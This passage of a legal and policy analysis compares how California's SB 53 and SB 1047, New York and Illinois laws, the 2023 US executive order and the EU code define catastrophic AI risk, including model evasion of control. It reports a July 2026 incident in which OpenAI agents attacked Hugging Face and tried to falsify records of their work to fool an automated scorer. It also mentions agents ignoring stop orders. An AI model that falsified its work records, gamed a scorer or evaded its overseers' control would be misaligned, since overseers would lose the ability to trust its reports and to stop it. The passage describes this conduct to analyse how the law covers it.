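1. The law applies only if training took more than 10^26 operations. At 5 × 10^25 the model would be outside it, however good its chemistry.
2. The assistance is expert-level, and the chemist's own training makes no difference.
3. The exclusion for public information probably doesn't apply, since a diagnosis of this chemist's failed experiment is not available anywhere else.
4. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A nerve agent released in a crowded building could cause that many, so the dispute would be about likelihood.

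The last condition could be met even if the model provided little uplift. If the chemist would have solved the problem alone within a month, a court could still find that the model materially contributed to the attack.

If the risk is catastrophic, a large developer must handle it as its own framework describes and include it in the published summary, and may then release the model. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about the risk and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. Under the 2023 order, both developers would have had to report relevant test results, though the interim test list did not mention chemical weapons.

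The EU code fits this example best. Its CBRN category keeps the idea of lowering barriers and adds models that significantly increase the harm malicious actors can achieve. It therefore covers both help to a beginner and help that makes a trained chemist more dangerous. The code also names accidents, which had worried Homeland Security's weapons office but are missing from the weapons clauses of both American definitions.

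### Deaths and dollars

The states' thresholds are far lower than the one Shevlane and colleagues set for extreme risks. They also give developers something definite to assess, which the term "serious risk" did not.

The harm must come from a single incident, a requirement that matters much more for computer crime than for nerve agents. If a model carried out 20 separate ransomware attacks that each destroyed $100 million in property, no single attack would reach the threshold, even though the total would be $2 billion. A prosecutor might argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, but the laws don't define "incident". A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage.

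### Cyber attack as the model's own conduct

The cyber clause in 3(k) covers a model that enables attacks, whoever carries them out. SB 53 covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and itself carries out either a cyber attack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a power company's network, but approves each exploit and decides when to cut the supply, the cyber clause doesn't apply on a plain reading, because a person has supervised the attack throughout. It probably does apply if he gives the model a list of targets and leaves it to run unsupervised. The clause may therefore be less likely to apply the more closely a criminal supervises the model. A lawyer could answer that "oversight" means supervision by someone responsible, not by the attacker, but the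 definition doesn't limit it in that way. The EU code avoids the problem because it covers enabling an attack as well as automating one.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, helps explain this odd result. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the version of that spring. It covered models that could enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to such a model. This was close to an uplift test, and it applied equally to novices and experts. Three of the harms were:

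- CBRN weapons that caused mass casualties
- cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage
- crimes that a model committed autonomously and that caused at least $500 million in damage

By the time the legislature passed SB 1047, the cyber item included models that gave precise instructions for an attack. SB 53 puts cyber attacks and autonomous crimes in a single item, so both count only if there is no human oversight. The drafters appear to have merged the two. The committee's analysis doesn't explain why, but it justifies the category by arguing that models can now find and exploit flaws with little human prompting.

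The gap may shrink as models become more independent. In the British institute's 32-step test, models completed the whole simulated attack by themselves, which is what the state laws describe. But skilled criminals may still prefer to direct attacks themselves, and the definition in section 3(k) of the order fit those cases better.

### Evasion as a reportable incident

The third item in SB 53 is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It drops the order's requirement of deception or obfuscation, so it also covers an agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop. California's legislature also distinguished between causes of harm, which the 2023 definition had not done. It wrote in its findings that AI could pose catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

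State law covers evasion of control more fully than the order did. A developer must address in its framework the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. These requirements address dangers that arise before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026.

Deception can also be a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, provided that two conditions hold:

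- This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.
- It shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

It is unclear whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met this definition. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their work, which looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring, although the target was an automated scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. But small-scale falsification may not have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the attack itself might be better evidence of one.

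The public may never learn how California officials would answer, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and officials will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

### What Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have imposed much stricter requirements than SB 53. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut down a dangerous model, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the developer's spending on computing power for training. For a company that spent $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

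In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might create "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous. The criticism was reasonable, but the law he signed a year later has the same weakness. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and has no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biology models, so it does not cover a protein model such as ESM3.

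SB 53's revenue test for the main duties narrows its reach further. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, pointed out that small companies can also build powerful models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The legislature partly agreed, writing in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day require another law. For now, it asked the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year. The department may propose criteria based on what a model can do, according to the committee, but only legislators can adopt them.

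### Bills in Congress

When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reports. Several bills would have put some of these dangers into federal law, but none appears to have passed. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues proposed a federal review of the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but not for evasion of control. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department in a bill that names loss of control. The July 2024 bill to expand the Energy Department's AI work had also covered models that deceive their operators.

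The Congressional Research Service lists two more proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, though its title refers to civil rights rather than weapons or hacking. A 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set out security testing for frontier models. DLA Piper's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports calls for Congress to write expectations about cyber and CBRNE capabilities into law.

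California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. The voluntary access scheme in Executive Order 14409 is unlikely to qualify because it covers examining models before release and does not require developers to report incidents.

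### Was the order the source?

The clearest trace of the order in state law is its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech observed that SB 1047's threshold "mirrors" the one in the order, and that a state agency would have been able to adjust it, much as the Commerce Department could adjust the order's. Wiener introduced the bill about three months after Biden signed the order, and the figure is specific enough to make coincidence unlikely. SB 53 kept the figure, and New York and Illinois adopted it, so the order's provisional threshold is now in three state laws, although the order is no longer in force.

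The dangers are much harder to trace to the order. The California committee names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as the inspirations for SB 53, and does not mention Executive Order 14110. Some of the evidence it describes is older than the order, such as the drug-discovery program that Anderljung and colleagues had cited and a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got chatbots to suggest possible pandemic pathogens. The omission isn't conclusive, because Trump had revoked the order, which made it awkward to cite by September 2025. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a site that supported SB 1047, mentioned the order and the voluntary commitments of July 2023, but to argue that companies were already doing similar things, not to explain how the bill was drafted.

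New York and Illinois copied California, so they add no independent evidence. The Daily Herald describes the Illinois bill as modelled on the other two. The copying shows in the New York legislature's findings, which praise AI's potential for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a bigger concern in California. The findings repeat California's statement about catastrophic risks but omit its list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

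The EU's wording appears to come from the July 2023 commitments rather than from the order. Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage without binding force, lists CBRN risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication in the same sequence as the commitments, and repeats their phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The wording probably reached the Act through a code of conduct for AI developers that contains nearly the same list, which the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. The order's interim test list also came from the commitments, so the European and American texts seem to share a source. The AI Act was in turn one of the stated inspirations for SB 53.

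The state laws mainly require developers to publish a framework, and company policies are the best-documented source of that requirement. California's legislature found that the major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example.

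Anthropic published the first version of that policy on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the order. Its next safety level applied to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or that showed early autonomous abilities. This combined an uplift test with a concern about a model's own behaviour. On 26 October, four days before the order, OpenAI announced a team to prepare for risks from persuasion, cyber attack, CBRN threats and autonomous replication. Neither company could have taken its list from the published order. Both had signed the July commitments, and staff from both had helped write the two 2023 papers, so shared sources are a better explanation than copying in either direction.

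The order could have influenced the policies that came later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and both cover cyber attack, biological threats and autonomy. But OpenAI had announced its categories before the order, and Google DeepMind's researchers had helped write the May 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. These policies' similarity to the order therefore shows only that the companies and the government were worried about the same things.
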